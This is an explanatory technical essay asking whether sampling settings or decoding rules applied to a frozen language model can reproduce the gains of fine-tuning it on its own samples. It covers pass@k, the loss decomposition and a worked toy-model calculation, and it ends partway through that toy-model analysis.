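# Can changing how a frozen language model is sampled reproduce the effects of fine-tuning it on its own samples?

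## Sampling settings, training on a model's own samples, and what counts as reproducing the effect

A large language model writes text one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time. Before each new token, it calculates how likely each entry in its vocabulary is to come next. Software then picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Changing the sampling settings or fine-tuning the model can change the text it produces. Sampling settings change how the software picks from the probabilities without changing the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. Fine-tuning changes the weights through further training. The training text usually comes from people or a stronger model, but it can also come from the model being trained.

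In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues at Apple (2026) fine-tuned an open model on its own samples, which raised its score on a coding benchmark from 42.4% to 55.3%. Varying the original model's sampling temperature never raised its score above 43.5%.

That comparison doesn't settle whether sampling from the frozen model (the original, with its weights unchanged) can reproduce what fine-tuning does to the student (the same model after fine-tuning). Temperature is only one way to change how a model is sampled, and a benchmark score captures only part of what training changed. The answer depends on which sampling methods are allowed and which effects they must reproduce.

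### From probabilities to a token

The context is the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far. For each context, the network computes a score, or logit, for every token. Exponentiating the scores and dividing by the sum of the results gives the probabilities that make up the next-token distribution. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed in its own context. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024) points out that drawing tokens one after another from the unaltered distributions is therefore mathematically the same as drawing a complete answer from the model. A decoder is any procedure that turns these distributions into text. In practice, most software alters the distributions before drawing from them.

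Sampling at temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and then renormalises, dividing by the new total so the probabilities sum to 1. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka gives an example with five tokens whose probabilities are 0.50, 0.25, 0.15, 0.07 and 0.03. Setting T = 0.5 squares each probability before renormalising, which raises the top token's probability from 0.50 to 0.734. Setting T = 2 takes square roots instead, and the top token's probability falls from 0.50 to 0.348.

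| Setting | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.150 | 0.070 | 0.030 |
| T = 0.5 | 0.734 | 0.183 | 0.066 | 0.014 | 0.003 |
| T = 2 | 0.348 | 0.246 | 0.191 | 0.130 | 0.085 |
| Top-k = 3 | 0.556 | 0.278 | 0.167 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-p = 0.80 | 0.556 | 0.278 | 0.167 | 0 | 0 |

Low temperatures sharpen the distribution and high ones flatten it, but no positive temperature changes how the tokens rank by probability. As the temperature approaches zero, all the probability moves to the most likely token, and sampling approaches greedy decoding, which always picks that token.

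Truncation removes unlikely tokens. Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens and renormalises their probabilities. Top-p, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose total probability reaches p. With p = 0.80 in the example, the first two tokens total only 0.75, so top-p also keeps the third, which gives the same result as top-k with k = 3. The results can differ for other distributions. If the first token had a probability of 0.88, top-p would keep only that token, while top-k would still keep three. The tokens kept in a given context are called its retained set.

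The order of these operations matters. vLLM, the open-source program that the Apple researchers used, applies temperature first, then top-k and top-p, and then draws a token at random from what remains. At T = 2 and top-p = 0.80, the flattened probabilities in the table need four tokens to reach 0.80, and the fourth has about a 14% chance of being drawn. If truncation came first, only three tokens would survive and the fourth could never be drawn. The manual page for Debian's *llama-server*, another program for running models, lists a default order with temperature last. Top-k alone gives the same result in either order, because temperature doesn't change the ranking of the tokens. Identical settings can therefore define different decoders in different programs, which may explain why "T = 0.8, top-p = 0.95" behaves differently in two papers.

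### Training a model on its own samples

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on prompts paired with answers. The loss is the sum, over every token of every answer, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives that token, given the text before it. An optimiser adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the loss, which makes the model more likely to write text like the training answers. If the answers are random samples from some distribution, the average loss is lowest when the model's next-token distribution matches the one the answers came from.

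Developers normally take some care over where the answers come from. They pay people to write them, or ask a stronger model, or keep only those samples that pass a test. Simple self-distillation (SSD), the method of Zhang, Bai and colleagues, does without all of this:

1. Sample answers from the frozen model at a chosen training temperature and truncation. A single answer per prompt was enough.
2. Fine-tune the model on the raw outputs. The researchers discarded empty responses and one-line stubs, but they ran none of the programs and checked none for correctness.
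3. Sample from the student at an evaluation temperature and truncation, chosen separately.

For the headline result, the training samples were drawn at temperature 1.6 and the trained model was evaluated at temperature 0.9, both with top-k 20 and top-p 0.8.

The altered settings in step 1 are essential. If the samples came from the unaltered distribution, the student would already match its target and the average update would be zero. So what the student learns, on average, must come from the temperature and truncation. But a decoder can apply the same temperature and truncation to the frozen model without training. If fine-tuning only copied the altered distribution into the weights, we would expect some decoder to match the student, so the gap between the student and the frozen model needs explaining.

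Training a model on its own unchecked outputs may not help. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) reports that unfiltered generations can hurt performance. It describes a related method in which the model also judges its own answers before training on them.

### Measuring success over one attempt or several

Coding benchmarks run each generated program against a set of tests. The usual measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k samples for a problem passes, averaged over problems. With k = 1, pass@k is the chance that a single sample is correct.

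Drawing exactly k samples and recording whether one passes gives a noisy estimate. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, therefore draw a larger number n, count the c correct ones, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. The fraction is the chance that a random choice of k samples contains no correct one. Suppose 2 of 10 samples pass. Pass@1 is then 20%, and pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%. The tempting shortcut 1 − (1 − 0.2)⁵ gives 67%, and Chen and colleagues show that it is biased.

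Two models with the same pass@1 can have very different pass@k. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest has a pass@1 of 50%, and so does a model that solves every problem half the time. With five attempts, the first still scores 50%, while the second scores about 97%. The best sampling settings can also differ between the two measures. For a model with 679 million parameters, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because samples are more varied at higher temperatures, which makes it more likely that at least one of them is correct. The frozen model's "best temperature" therefore means little unless k is specified.

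### Which decoders may compete

The narrowest class of decoder uses global settings, with one temperature and one truncation rule for every token of every answer. The exponent 1/T and the truncation thresholds are fixed, but their effect varies a little with context. Top-p, for example, keeps more tokens where the distribution is flat than where it is peaked. Global settings are also what most users can control. Welleck and colleagues observe that commercial interfaces increasingly hide the next-token distribution and let customers set only a few parameters.

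A token-level rule can be any function that takes the current next-token distribution and returns another one to draw from, which gives it much more freedom than a global setting. For instance, a rule might take the most likely token whenever its probability exceeds 0.7 and otherwise sample at T = 1.5, which no global setting can imitate. Published rules include η-sampling, in which the cutoff for unlikely tokens depends partly on how spread out the distribution is. Welleck and colleagues call such methods "sampling adapters", although they also include methods that consult a second model. Because a token-level rule uses only the current distribution, it must treat two contexts alike if the frozen model gives the same probabilities in both, even when the most likely token is right in one and wrong in the other. Training can change the probabilities differently in each context.

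Whole-answer procedures, which Welleck and colleagues call meta-generation, spend extra computation on complete or partial answers before settling on one. Chen and colleagues' code model Codex-S solved 37.7% of problems with one sample per problem. It solved 44.5% when they drew 100 programs per problem and returned the one with the highest average log-probability per token, without changing the weights or using any outside check on the answers. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) use a more elaborate procedure. They sample approximately from the power distribution, in which each whole answer has a probability proportional to the model's own probability for it raised to a power above 1.

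These classes are nested because every global setting is a token-level rule, and a whole-answer procedure may use any token-level rule. If global settings fail to match a student, a procedure from one of the wider classes might still match it. A proof that all token-level rules fail would also rule out global settings, but not whole-answer procedures.

A fair comparison must also limit outside help. Codex-S reached 77.5% when Chen and colleagues used the benchmark's own tests to choose one of the 100 programs, but those tests provided information that SSD never had. A decoder also gets outside help if it takes tokens from a model that has already been trained on its own samples. Such experiments can show where a gain arises, but not that the frozen model could have produced it alone.

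### What a match would have to match

The least demanding sense of "reproduce" is getting an equal score on the same benchmark at the same k. An equal score is the easiest result to test for and may be all that matters to someone who just wants working code, but it is weak evidence about anything else.

A stricter standard requires the same distribution of outputs, meaning that for every prompt, the decoder gives each possible answer the same probability as the student does at its evaluation settings. This is equivalent to the two having the same next-token distribution in every context that either can reach. No one can list all possible answers, so researchers use partial checks, such as comparing pass@k at several values of k or token probabilities in a sample of contexts.

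Such checks can reveal differences that do not show up in pass@1. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares a model trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for answers a checker accepts, to a decoder that follows the untrained model for about 96% of tokens and uses the trained model's choice for the rest. On 120 competition mathematics problems, the trained model scored 19.3% with one attempt and the mixture 18.4%. With 256 attempts, the trained model solved 61.4% of the problems and the mixture 67.5%. These figures concern reinforcement learning and do not carry over to SSD, but there too, methods with similar pass@1 scores can differ when given more attempts.

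The last sense of reproducing the effect is matching the student's behaviour on tasks it wasn't trained on. Fine-tuning changes weights that every prompt uses, so a student trained on programming may get better or worse at mathematics. Zhang, Bai and colleagues trained only on competitive-programming problems but also tested the students on mathematics, code comprehension and general knowledge. A decoder reproduces the training in this sense only if it matches both the student's gains and its declines without a change of settings. In practice, many users would prefer a decoder that fails this test, because they could use it for code and switch it off for everything else.

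If the frozen model, with its sampling changed, had exactly the same output distribution as the fine-tuned model on every prompt, it would also match the fine-tuned model's benchmark score and its performance on other tasks. If the distributions match only on the benchmark's prompts, that guarantees only an equal benchmark score. An equal score doesn't guarantee that the distributions match or that the models perform equally well on other tasks.

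### Why the answer matters

The question matters partly because fine-tuning takes computation that would be hard to justify if a global sampling setting or a token-level rule could match the result. In the Apple experiments, the researchers generated about 10,000 answers and then trained on eight B200 graphics processors, running 2,500 steps for the ordinary instruction-following models. This work is done once, and the fine-tuned model then uses as much computation per token as the frozen one. *Self-Verified Distillation* describes this kind of fine-tuning as a way to amortise the computation spent on generating samples. A global setting needs no training and adds practically no computation to each answer, and most token-level rules add only slightly more.

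Whole-answer procedures, by contrast, require extra computation for every answer. Karan and Du's method builds an answer in blocks and, after each block, repeatedly regenerates the text from a random point onwards, keeping or rejecting each new version. With 16 blocks and ten regenerations per block, the configuration that Zhang, Lu and colleagues tested, a full-length answer takes roughly 43 times as many tokens as an ordinary sample. That multiple follows from the algorithm, since each regeneration rewrites about half of the existing text on average. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls the standard sampler "both expensive and slow-mixing" and proposes a replacement that concentrates on the points where the model is most uncertain and runs up to 12.6 times faster. Suppose a training run used as much computation as a million ordinary answers. Training and then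 sampling normally would use less computation in total than a decoder with the 43-fold multiple after about 24,000 answers. The decoder would therefore be the better choice for a handful of difficult problems, but almost certainly not for a public service.

The other reason for interest is what a gain after training implies about the model's abilities. Zhang, Lu and colleagues say it is still debated whether reinforcement learning teaches new reasoning abilities or mainly brings out existing ones, and the same question arises for SSD. Sebastian Raschka notes that sampling settings cannot add knowledge or reasoning ability to a model. So if changing a setting alone matched the student's gain, the frozen model must already have had the ability, and the usual settings left it unused. Karan and Du similarly argue from their own results that base models are much more capable at single attempts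 than current sampling methods reveal.

Finding no global setting that matches the student does not show that the student's ability is new, since a token-level rule or a whole-answer procedure might still bring it out of the frozen model. Zhang, Bai and colleagues interpret their result as a sign of latent capability, "not realized under fixed decoding alone", even though their sweep of the frozen model fell well short of the student. That interpretation is reasonable because their method brings in no outside answers, but it stretches the word "capability" somewhat. The original Codex model solved 28.8% of its benchmark in one attempt and 70.2% when Chen and colleagues allowed 100 attempts and counted any success. Whether it "could" solve the additional problems depends on how much searching is allowed, and a decoder that needs a great deal of searching to equal the student is poor evidence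 that training added nothing.

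## What the mathematics says about decoding one token at a time

To support their coding result, Zhang, Bai and colleagues derive how fine-tuning on altered samples changes the next-token distribution, considering one context at a time. They conclude that "decode-only" tuning, which changes the sampling settings but not the weights, cannot match SSD. The algebra is correct, but it rules out less than they conclude.

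### Training on unaltered samples

Write r(v) for the probability that the student gives to token v in some context. When v appears in the training data, the optimiser moves the weights in the direction that raises log r(v), written ∇ log r(v). At the start of training the student and the frozen model are identical. If the samples came from the frozen model at T = 1 with no truncation, token v would therefore turn up with probability r(v), and the average update would be

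Σ r(v) ∇ log r(v) = Σ ∇ r(v) = ∇ Σ r(v) = ∇ 1 = 0.

The first step holds because ∇ log r(v) equals ∇ r(v) divided by r(v), and the last because the probabilities sum to 1. Training on a drawn token raises that token's probability, and training on any other token lowers it. These effects cancel when every token is drawn as often as its probability implies.

The update is zero only on average. A finite batch of samples never matches the model's probabilities exactly, so individual updates are not zero and the weights drift slightly. The average update then points back towards the frozen model, because the samples still come from it. Repeated training on a small set of answers can also make the model fit chance features of that set. None of these effects is a reason to expect better code. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by weighting each sample by its reward, while SSD relies only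 on the temperature and truncation used to generate the samples.

### The target and the parts of the loss

Let p(v) be the frozen model's probability for token v, a the training temperature and S the retained set. The student's training target in that context is

q(v) = p(v)^(1/a) / Σ p(u)^(1/a) for v in S, and q(v) = 0 for every other token,

where the sum runs over the tokens u in S. Take the five-token distribution from the previous section, with probabilities 0.50, 0.25, 0.15, 0.07 and 0.03. Training at a = 2 and top-p = 0.80 keeps four tokens, and the target is 0.380, 0.269, 0.208, 0.142 and 0.

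The average loss in this context is L = −Σ q(v) log r(v), which is smallest when r equals q. Zhang, Bai and colleagues rearrange it in two steps to separate the effects of truncation and temperature.

First, let M be the total probability that the student gives to the retained set, and let r_S(v) = r(v)/M be its distribution within that set. Then log r(v) = log M + log r_S(v) for every retained token, and since q gives no weight to any other token,

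L = −log M − Σ q(v) log r_S(v).

Second, apply the training temperature to r_S. This gives a new distribution r_S,a(v) = r_S(v)^(1/a)/Z, where Z = Σ r_S(v)^(1/a). Rearranging, log r_S(v) = a log r_S,a(v) + a log Z. Substituting this into the second part of the loss gives

L = −log M + (1 − a) H_(1/a)(r_S) + a KL(q ‖ r_S,a) + a H(q).

Here H(q) is the Shannon entropy of the target, which measures how spread out it is. It doesn't depend on the student, so it doesn't affect training. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. H_(1/a) is the Rényi entropy of order 1/a; Shannon entropy is the case of order 1. The general formula is H_α(r) = log(Σ r(v)^α)/(1 − α), and setting α = 1/a gives −a log Z = (1 − a) H_(1/a)(r_S).

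The last identity has a counterpart in physics. The sampling temperature enters the loss in the same way that physical temperature a enters a system's free energy, −a log Z. *Rényi Entropy and Free Energy* (Baez, 2011) shows that if the temperature of a system in equilibrium suddenly changes, the most work the system can do while settling, divided by the change in temperature, is the Rényi entropy of its original state.

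The numbers for the five-token example, using natural logarithms, show how the parts trade off:

| Part of the loss | Before training | When r = q |
|---|---|---|
| Retained probability, −log M | 0.030 | 0 |
| Rényi entropy, (1 − a) H_(1/a)(r_S) | −1.271 | −1.355 |
| Alignment, a KL(q ‖ r_S,a) | 0 | 0.030 |
| Constant, a H(q) | 2.650 | 2.650 |
| Total | 1.410 | 1.325 |

The first part falls as the student moves probability into the retained set. The entropy part has a negative coefficient whenever the training temperature is above 1, so raising the entropy reduces this part of the loss and flattens the distribution over the retained tokens. A training temperature below 1 would sharpen the distribution instead. The alignment part starts at zero, because the target is the frozen model's distribution at temperature a, and it grows as the student's distribution moves away from the frozen model's.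 In the example, flattening adds 0.030 to the loss through the alignment part and subtracts 0.085 through the entropy part. Further flattening would add more than it subtracted.

These parts have different effects at locks and forks. If truncation leaves a single token at a lock, the loss is just −log M, because a distribution over one token has no entropy and nothing to align. Training then moves all the probability from the distractors to that token. At a fork, several tokens survive truncation. Training still removes the tail, but it also evens out the probabilities of the surviving tokens, without restoring any that truncation discarded. The same training rule therefore treats locks and forks differently without anyone labeling them, because the frozen model's distribution determines how many tokens survive at each position.

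How cleanly this works depends on the sampling settings. At a lock, for example, the right token might have a probability of 0.90 and five distractors 0.02 each. At T = 1, top-p = 0.80 keeps only the right token. At T = 1.6, the training temperature in the headline experiment, the right token's probability falls to 0.68, and the same top-p also keeps two distractors. Training would then raise the probability of those two and remove the other three.

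Zhang, Bai and colleagues also use the decomposition to explain how a student can become more concentrated overall yet respond more to its evaluation temperature. Training lowers the entropy of the full distribution by removing the tail, while evaluation temperature mainly affects the tokens that remain. Within a fixed retained set, entropy rises with temperature T at a rate of Var/T³, where Var is the variance of the log-probabilities before tempering, weighted by the tempered distribution. At a lock where training has left only one token, this variance is zero and temperature has no effect. The variance is larger at a fork that retains several tokens with unequal probabilities, where raising the temperature shifts probability to the less likely ones.

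### Temperatures multiply

The analysis so far describes the direction in which the loss moves the student. To predict how the student will behave when sampled, Zhang, Bai and colleagues assume ideal fit, meaning that the student's next-token distribution r equals the target q. They present this as a local approximation, and with truncation it can never hold exactly. The gradient of the loss with respect to a token's logit is r(v) − q(v). For a discarded token, q(v) is zero, so the gradient is r(v), which is always positive. Training therefore keeps lowering the logit, but no finite logit makes the probability exactly zero.

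Ideal fit has a simple consequence when training uses no truncation. The student's distribution is then proportional to p(v)^(1/a). Sampling from it at evaluation temperature b raises each probability to the power 1/b, and

(p(v)^(1/a))^(1/b) = p(v)^(1/(ab)).

The normalising constants cancel, so the student at temperature b has the same next-token distribution as the frozen model at temperature ab. For instance, training at 1.6 and sampling at 0.9 is equivalent to sampling the frozen model at 1.44. Because this is true in every context, the two match on every measure, including pass@k and performance on other tasks. Under these assumptions, a user could reproduce all the effects of the fine-tuning run by changing the frozen model's temperature. Zhang, Bai and colleagues accept this case as an exception to their conclusion.

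The exception is a little wider than they make it, because top-k keeps the same tokens at every temperature. A student that fits samples truncated only by top-k therefore also matches the frozen model at temperature ab, provided the frozen model uses the same top-k. Top-p is different because its cutoff depends on the total probability of the leading tokens, which changes with temperature. If a sampling setting cannot reproduce an ideally fitted student, top-p must be the reason.

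### What a single pass can do

Zhang, Bai and colleagues show that applying temperature, top-k and top-p once each, in any order, leads to the same form of distribution. The tokens that remain are the first m in the frozen model's ranking, for some m, and their probabilities are proportional to p(v)^(1/T). This is because temperature leaves the ranking unchanged, and top-k and top-p each keep only the top of it. The order can affect only the value of m.

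Ji, Khamis and colleagues (2026) derive the same form in a different way in *Composable Decoding on the Probability Simplex*. They treat decoding as choosing, from all distributions over a permitted set of tokens, the one that maximises the average logit plus a constant λ times the entropy. The solution is ordinary sampling at temperature λ within that set. Top-k and top-p are two ways of choosing the set.

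Two constraints follow from this normal form. The first is that a decoder of this kind cannot keep a token without keeping every token ranked above it. If the best continuation at a fork is in fourth place behind two distractors, then any setting that admits it also admits the distractors. The second constraint concerns the log-odds between tokens, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. For any two surviving tokens,

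log[new probability of i / new probability of j] = (1/T) log[p(i)/p(j)].

Temperature multiplies every log-odds value by the same factor, 1/T, so the decoder cannot bring two good continuations closer together while moving a surviving distractor further from both. Zhang, Bai and colleagues call these constraints "prefix rigidity" and "power rigidity", and consider them the reason sweeping the frozen model's temperature changed its score so little.

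The case for a conflict between locks and forks is clearest in the standard order, which applies temperature before top-p. Suppose the decoder should keep only the right token at the lock above, where one token has probability 0.90 and five have 0.02 each, and at least three tokens at a fork with probabilities 0.40, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. After temperature is applied, the top-p threshold must be no higher than the top token's probability at the lock and higher than the combined probability of the top two tokens at the fork.

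| Temperature | To keep three tokens at the fork, top-p must be above | To keep one token at the lock, top-p must be at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.42 |

At T = 1, a wide range of top-p thresholds satisfies both requirements. At T = 2 the range is very narrow, and at T = 3 no threshold satisfies both. Raising the temperature lowers both limits, so a user can compensate at first by lowering top-p. The range eventually disappears because the lock's limit falls faster in this example. This tends to happen when the probability outside the top token is spread over many distractors, but it need not happen for every pair of contexts.

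### A decoder with two stages

Zhang, Bai and colleagues call the difference between SSD and decode-only tuning "structural, not merely parametric". The normal form supports this only if the student can do something outside that form, and under ideal fit it cannot. The student's target is a power of the frozen model's probabilities on its top-ranked tokens, and applying evaluation settings to it gives another power on a possibly shorter list. In every context, the student keeps a token only if it also keeps every token the frozen model ranks higher, and it scales the log-odds between all surviving tokens by the same factor, 1/(ab).

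The difference is in how the number of surviving tokens varies across contexts. Top-p at temperature a determines which tokens the student keeps, while the final probabilities reflect temperature ab. A single pass has only one temperature, so its top-p can act only on the unaltered probabilities or at the temperature used for sampling.

A single pass of temperature, top-p and top-k on the frozen model can't always reproduce the student, even when the student has learned nothing beyond the altered distribution. Suppose the frozen model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 in context A, and gives six tokens 0.50, 0.46, 0.02, 0.01, 0.005 and 0.005 in context B. Training at a = 2 with top-p = 0.80 keeps one token in A and three in B. If the ideally fitted student is then sampled at b = 0.5 with no further truncation, the temperatures multiply to 1, so the surviving tokens return to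 their original proportions. A single pass on the frozen model must also use T = 1 to match those proportions. Its top-p must then be above 0.96 to keep three tokens in B, but at most 0.95 to keep only one in A. Adding top-k doesn't help, because k must be at least 3 for B, and that keeps both tokens in A.

A decoder with two stages reproduces it easily:

1. Apply the training temperature and truncation to the frozen model's distribution, and renormalise.
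2. Apply the evaluation temperature and truncation to the result, renormalise again, and draw a token.

The first stage produces q, which under ideal fit is the student's distribution. The second applies the same operations to q that the evaluation software applies to the student's distribution. The frozen model with this decoder and the student therefore have the same next-token distribution in every context, and the same probability for every complete answer. This is the strictest of the three senses of "reproduce". The settings are the same for every token, so the decoder doesn't need to detect locks or forks. It is a token-level rule because it uses only the current distribution, and it adds only a little arithmetic on probabilities that the frozen model has already computed.

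Zhang, Bai and colleagues' formula for the student's advantage leads to the same conclusion. Under ideal fit, the student's probability of choosing a useful token equals the frozen model's probability at the evaluation temperature multiplied by two gains, one from removing the tail and one from reshaping the distribution over the retained tokens. When a = 1, only the gain from removing the tail remains. If the frozen model assigns probability 0.90 to the right token and 0.96 to the retained set, the student assigns the right token 0.90/0.96, or about 0.94. Every quantity in the formula comes from the frozen model's probabilities, so a decoder with access to them can obtain both gains without training.

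The theorem shows only that a single pass with global settings cannot exactly match the student in every context. A single pass that differs from the student in some contexts could still earn the same benchmark score or a better one, and the theorem does not quantify the difference. Zhang, Bai and colleagues state at the start of their proof that they are considering "a single global decode-only policy", but the broader claim that decode-only tuning cannot match SSD omits this qualification.

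Token-level rules can also go beyond the normal form. Ji and colleagues built a decoder for frozen models that adds a separate bonus to each token's logit, with smaller bonuses for tokens that are already likely to appear among several samples. The bonuses change log-odds by different amounts, so the second constraint doesn't apply. On 500 competition mathematics problems, this decoder raised the pass@1 of Qwen2.5-7B from 62.8% to 65.2% at a temperature setting of 0.25, compared with top-k sampling. Part of the gain may come from sharpening alone, because the decoder's formula also concentrates the distribution more than top-k does at the same setting. Such rules are practical, since the researchers' software runs them inside two widely used programs, Hugging Face Transformers and vLLM, through custom functions that modify the logits before sampling.

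### The "truncate first" objection

Zhang, Bai and colleagues consider an objection that comes close to the two-stage decoder. A decoder could choose the retained set with top-p first and apply temperature afterwards, so that a high temperature no longer lets distractors back in. In the lock-and-fork example, top-p = 0.80 at T = 1 keeps one token at the lock and three at the fork. Sampling the retained tokens at T = 3 then leaves the lock unchanged and gives the fork's tokens probabilities of about 0.38, 0.35 and 0.27, which the standard order could not do at that temperature.

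They reply that truncating first "shifts the compromise" without producing the main effect of SSD. The set of tokens kept still depends on the frozen model's probabilities. Top-p keeps some distractors at a lock if the model gives them too much probability, and discards a good branch at a fork if the model gives it too little. Changing the temperature afterwards can't remove those distractors or restore that branch.

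Under ideal fit, both points apply to the student as much as to the decoder. SSD also chooses its retained set from the frozen model's probabilities, but it does so earlier, when it generates the training samples. Any distractor left after that truncation becomes part of the target, while any good branch it removes has a target probability of zero, so training pushes that branch down. When the training temperature is 1 and evaluation uses no truncation, the ideally fitted student and the truncate-first decoder are the same. At other training temperatures, the two-stage decoder removes the remaining difference.

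The reply therefore works only if the student departs from ideal fit. Zhang, Bai and colleagues say that training changes the logits directly, so "ranks can move" and the gap between good tokens and the tail can widen by different amounts in different contexts. Measured against the frozen model, such a student could escape both constraints. For example, if a correct token moved from fourth place to first, truncation could keep it without keeping the three tokens that used to rank above it.

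But their loss gives no reason to expect such moves. Its minimum in each context is q, which ranks the retained tokens exactly as the frozen model does. Stopping before the minimum doesn't change the ranking either, if the optimiser can adjust the logits in each context independently and takes small steps. Each logit moves in proportion to q(v) − r(v), so if a retained token and a lower-ranked one became equally probable during training, the one with the larger target, which is always the one the frozen model ranked higher, would pull ahead again. The logits of two discarded tokens both fall, and the gap between them shrinks without closing. A partly trained student would keep some of its tail, so the two-stage decoder would no longer match it exactly, but its tokens would still be in the frozen model's order.

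Real training doesn't adjust each context independently, which could support the reply. All contexts share one set of weights, so an update made for one changes the probabilities in others. The researchers also sampled only one answer per prompt, so in most contexts the student was trained on a single token drawn from q, not the whole distribution. The rest of its distribution had to come from what it learned in similar contexts. This pooling could correct an error that the frozen model makes in one context but not in others like it, and it could just as well spread an error. The student may also reach contexts during evaluation that never came up in the training samples, and the loss doesn't measure its distribution there.

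Some departures of this kind would also be impossible for any token-level rule to reproduce, including the two-stage decoder, because training can produce different probabilities in two contexts where the frozen model gives identical ones. Experiments are needed to determine whether trained students differ from their targets in this way, and whether the differences help them write correct programs.

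## An exact calculation in a small artificial model

Zhang, Bai and colleagues also built a toy model to illustrate the conflict between locks and forks. The model is a table of probabilities, with no neural network, and applying the training temperature and truncation to that table produces the student. Ideal fit therefore holds exactly, and the chance of success under any decoder can be calculated by arithmetic. They compared the frozen model with its student under one kind of decoder. Under other decoders, the frozen model can equal or beat the student's published result.

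### The toy and its published results

The model has a vocabulary of 16 tokens. It starts at a root, where two tokens lead to paths that can succeed and the other 14 fail at once. Each path then passes through one fork and three locks, and at each of these only one token is right and any other causes failure.

| State | Four listed probabilities, in order | Right tokens | Shared by the other 12 tokens |
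|---|---|---|---|
| Root | 0.329, 0.200, 0.190, 0.126 | second and third | 0.155 |
| Fork | 0.280, 0.148, 0.144, 0.140 | second | 0.288 |
| Lock | 0.750, 0.055, 0.050, 0.037 | first | 0.108 |

The probabilities of the other 12 tokens shrink by a constant factor from one to the next. The chance of success is

P = R × F × L³,

where R is the chance of drawing either right token at the root, F the chance of drawing the right one at the fork, and L the same chance at a lock. Greedy decoding never succeeds, because the most likely token is wrong at both the root and the fork.

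Zhang and colleagues made the student using a training temperature of 0.9 and top-p of 0.85. These settings leave two tokens at a lock, with probabilities of 94.8% and 5.2%. Five tokens remain at the fork, where the right one has 16.9% and the most likely wrong one has 34.4%. Four remain at the root, where the wrong token is still the most likely, at 40.6%.

Zhang and colleagues then varied the evaluation temperature with top-p fixed at 0.80, applying temperature before top-p. The frozen toy model's best success rate was 8.32%, at T = 0.639, and the student's was 13.77%, at T = 2.091. At low temperature the frozen model was slightly ahead, with 6.4% against 5.5%, but at high temperature it fell to 0.3% while the student reached 13.8%. They repeated the search with six top-p values from 0.65 to 0.90, and the student's best score was higher every time, by 1.4 to 5.4 percentage points.

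### Why the best temperatures are where they are

The student's result can be recomputed by hand. At a lock, the frozen toy model gives the right token a probability of 0.750 and the distractor 0.055. Raising these to the power 1/0.9 gives 0.726 and 0.040, and dividing by their sum gives the student's published probabilities of 94.8% and 5.2%. Sampling the student at T = 2.091 flattens these to 80.03% and 19.97%. The right token alone then just reaches the top-p threshold of 0.80, so the decoder discards the distractor and every lock is safe.

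At about T = 2.094, the right token's share drops below 80% and the distractor can be sampled again. Each lock then succeeds only about 80% of the time, all three succeed about 51% of the time, and the overall success rate falls from 13.8% to about 7%. So, to within the precision of the search, the student's best temperature is the highest at which top-p = 0.80 still removes the lock's last distractor.

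The same calculation works for the other states. At T = 2.091, three tokens survive at the root, and the two correct ones have a combined probability of 60.2%. Four tokens survive at the fork, and the correct one has a probability of 22.9%. Multiplying 0.602 by 0.229 gives 0.138, which matches the published figure.

The fork calculation needs one probability that the published table omits. Zhang and colleagues report that at the frozen toy model's best temperature, the four tokens left at the fork have shares of 48.2%, 17.8%, 17.0% and 17.0%. The last two shares imply two tokens with probabilities of about 0.144, but the table lists only one. The other must be the first of the remaining 12 tokens. That fits a tail in which each token is half as likely as the one before, since 0.144 is half of 0.288.

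With this tail, the frozen toy model's best temperature is also just below a truncation threshold. At T = 0.639, the four leading tokens at the fork hold 80.01% of the probability, just enough for top-p = 0.80 to exclude the rest. Any noticeably higher temperature admits a fifth token, which is wrong, and the success rate drops from 8.3% to about 7.2%. At a slightly higher temperature still, top-p starts to keep a distractor at the locks as well. By T = 1, the right token at a lock has only 75% of the probability.

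At their best temperatures, the two models keep the same tokens: one at each lock, four at the fork and three at the root. The student does better only because the tokens it keeps have more nearly equal probabilities, which helps when a wrong token is the most likely one. The product of its training and evaluation temperatures is 1.88, compared with 0.639 for the frozen model. Training removed enough of the tail that decoding can use a much higher temperature without readmitting distractors.

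### Other decoders on the frozen toy

A decoder can also exclude distractors by truncating before it applies temperature. The results below are new calculations from the published table, except for the two best scores that Zhang and colleagues report for temperature-first decoding at top-p = 0.80.

| Model and decoder | Right at root | Right at fork | Right at each lock | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
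| Frozen, T = 0.639, then top-p 0.80 | 46.9% | 17.8% | 100% | 8.3% |
| Student, T = 2.091, then top-p 0.80 | 60.2% | 22.9% | 100% | 13.8% |
| Frozen, two-stage decoder | 60.2% | 22.9% | 100% | 13.8% |
| Frozen, top-p 0.71, then T = 1.88 | 60.2% | 22.9% | 100% | 13.8% |
| Frozen, top-p 0.71, then T = 2.091 | 60.9% | 23.1% | 100% | 14.1% |
| Frozen, top-p 0.71, then very high T | 66.7% | 25.0% | 100% | 16.7% |
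| Frozen, T = 1, top-p 0.55 | 54.2% | 25.9% | 100% | 14.0% |

The two-stage decoder, given the student's training and evaluation settings, scores 13.77% by construction.

The toy model doesn't need a two-stage decoder, however. Applying top-p = 0.71 to the unaltered probabilities keeps one token at a lock, because its probability of 0.750 exceeds the threshold. At the fork, the top three tokens total 0.572 and the fourth brings the total to 0.716, so four survive. At the root, two tokens total 0.529 and three total 0.719, so three survive. These are the same tokens that the student keeps at its best temperature. Any threshold from 0.58 to 0.71 gives the same result, so the match doesn't depend on careful tuning.

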